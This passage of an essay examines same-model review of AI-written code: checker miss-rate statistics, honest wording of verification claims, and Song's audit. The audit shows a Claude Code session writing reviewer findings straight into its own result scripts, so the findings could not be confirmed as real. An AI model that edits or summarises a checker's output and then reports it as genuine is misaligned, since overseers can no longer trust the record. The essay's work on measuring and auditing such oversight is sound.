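Suppose the checker misses 12 of the proposer's 50 errors. The observed miss rate is 24%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 14% to 37%. If the checker missed none of the 50, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, because a checker with a 5.8% miss rate would catch all 50 one time in 20. (The Wilson method puts the upper limit at 7.1%.) To lower the 6% limit to 1%, the checker would have to catch about 300 errors without a miss.

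The team then runs the same checker on comparable errors by other authors. If it misses 5 of 50, or 10%, Ghanem's ratio is 2.4. This isn't clear evidence of correlated failure, because the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 6.3, which includes 1, the value for independence. With 200 errors in each group and the same miss rates, the interval would be about 1.5 to 3.9. Getting a usable miss rate therefore takes far fewer errors than showing that the checker is worse on its own model's errors. To attribute the difference to shared weights, the team would also need to run an unrelated checker on both sets, as in the crossed design described earlier.

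These intervals cover only the chance involved in sampling errors, not the possibility of new kinds of error. Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired gates had a clean result with an upper limit of 1.8%, but the same gates accepted 23.3% of the work with new kinds of damage, and the lower end of that interval is about 14%. A team that changes its checker's prompt after studying 50 errors also needs new errors for the next measurement.

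### What two wordings entitle a reader to believe

If a company describes its same-model review of the sales patch as "independently verified", a safety engineer who knows IEEE 1012 might think that separate people, with their own management and budget, examined the patch. Other readers will probably assume at least that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the proposer's, and so expect the checker's miss rate on planted errors to hold for this proposer's errors too.

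The phrase is ambiguous between a procedural and a statistical sense. The company could defend it in the procedural sense, since the review ran separately, but someone deciding whether to rely on the patch cares about the statistical sense.

A more accurate wording is "reviewed by a second instance of the same model in a fresh context; shared errors not excluded". A reader can conclude that another run of the model examined the patch without the proposer's conversation and did not reject it. This is some evidence that the patch is correct if the checker accepts correct patches more often than wrong ones. It is little or no evidence against an error that the model makes consistently, such as a false belief about the date library. The wording gives no error rate, so the reader can't calculate how many wrong patches get through.

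The second wording could become a stock phrase. Adding the results of the measurement and the outside check would tell the reader more: "The same model reviewed the patch in a fresh context, with the user's request. In our last test, it missed 12 of 50 errors it had made itself. The total for January matches the accounts." If the proposer gets 100 of every 1,000 outputs wrong, the reader can expect about 24 of those to pass the review, and plausibly anywhere from 14 to 37. The match with the accounts is evidence from outside the model, but only for January.

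### The audit of Song's review records

Song's experiments on fresh-session review show why it can matter what a team records about its checker. Song planned to call Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's API but did not have enough credit, so the same-model reviews ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through Claude Code. The Claude Code session that launched the reviewers also copied their findings into structured files, and nobody kept the reviewers' original responses.

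Before the later paper, Song audited the records of all 900 review sessions. The 540 reviews by other developers' models each had a model name, a duration and a separate timestamp. The 360 same-model reviews had no raw output, and in several runs all 30 files had the same timestamp. In one run of same-session reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

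The findings may still be genuine, because the Claude Code session might have pasted real responses into the script before running it. But without the original responses, Song could not confirm that the findings were unedited model output, so Song excluded the run. Its F1 was 19.4%, compared with 25.7% and 28.6% for the other two runs of the same kind, so including it had made same-session review look worse.

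The table shows how the exclusion affected Song's comparisons with a fresh session. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of review were equally good, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Fresh session compared with | p with the run included | p with the run excluded |
|---|---|---|
| A second pass in the same session | 0.004 | 0.004 |
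| A fresh session with the request | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| A single review in the same session | 0.043 | 0.26 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, all three differences are significant with the run included, but only one is significant without it. The middle p-value changed even though the excluded run was not part of that comparison, because the adjustment depends on all three comparisons.

Song describes the remaining same-model records as unverified, which is all anyone can now establish about them. An auditor with the original responses could have compared each finding with its source. Auditors also need the raw output to discover later whether a program misread the checker's verdict or a summary left out a fault.

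The audit was partly a same-model check. Song discloses that Claude Code wrote the audit scripts, recomputed the reported numbers and checked the manuscript against the data. The main finding does not depend much on the model's judgement, because anyone with the files can search a script for identical sentences. The choice of what to search for depends more on judgement, and a model could have overlooked other signs of trouble. Song offers the records and scripts on request, so other people can look for those signs.

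### Records that an outsider can verify

The append-only log in Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness is harder to alter unnoticed, because its entries form a chain of hashes and a later change to any entry breaks the chain. An outsider with only the folder from a run can use a program the researchers released to confirm that every step marked "done" has a verdict. Judging from its design, the log could also hold the model version, the hash of the checker's context and the raw response.

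A chain of hashes protects an entry only after the software has written it. In Song's experiment, the reviewers' responses passed through a Claude Code session before reaching the result files. If those files had gone into such a log, the chain would have preserved the doubtful findings unchanged. The software that receives the checker's response therefore has to write the entry directly, before either model can edit or summarise it.

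Complete records can also expose private code or customer data. A team can keep the full context in its own storage, publish only its hash, and show the original text to an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. Other readers then have to trust the auditor about evidence they can't see, as they do with METR's report on Anthropic.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

A sceptic could object that disclosing the shared weights takes little effort and does not lower the miss rate. If every product carries the same disclosure, readers will learn to ignore it, and a company might use it to shift the blame for errors it could have prevented.

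The objection is reasonable if the disclosure only names the model. Reporting a miss rate takes more work. A proposer that is wrong 10% of the time has to produce about 500 outputs to yield 50 errors, and someone has to judge all 500 without relying on the model. After doing this, the team knows whether its check is worth running and can compare it with another model or a test suite. It may then change the system before customers read the disclosure.

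Song's audit changed a conclusion, and readers could correct their beliefs only because Song published the result. A reader of the first version could have redesigned a review process around claims that the corrected version no longer supports. Song credits a public review by Evgenii Arsentev with prompting the additions in the second version of the later paper.

An entry of "not measured" can also be useful. A customer who sees it beside the miss rate knows not to multiply the proposer's error rate by a miss rate measured on planted errors, and can ask for a measurement or add an outside check.

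None of this shows how ordinary readers respond, and Sion and April leave that question open too. Researchers could test the wordings by giving two groups of programmers the same patches, some of them faulty, and telling one group that the patches were "independently verified" and the other that the model that wrote them had also reviewed them. If both groups ran the code equally often and accepted equally many faulty patches, the sceptic would be right about the wording, though not about the value of measuring the miss rate.
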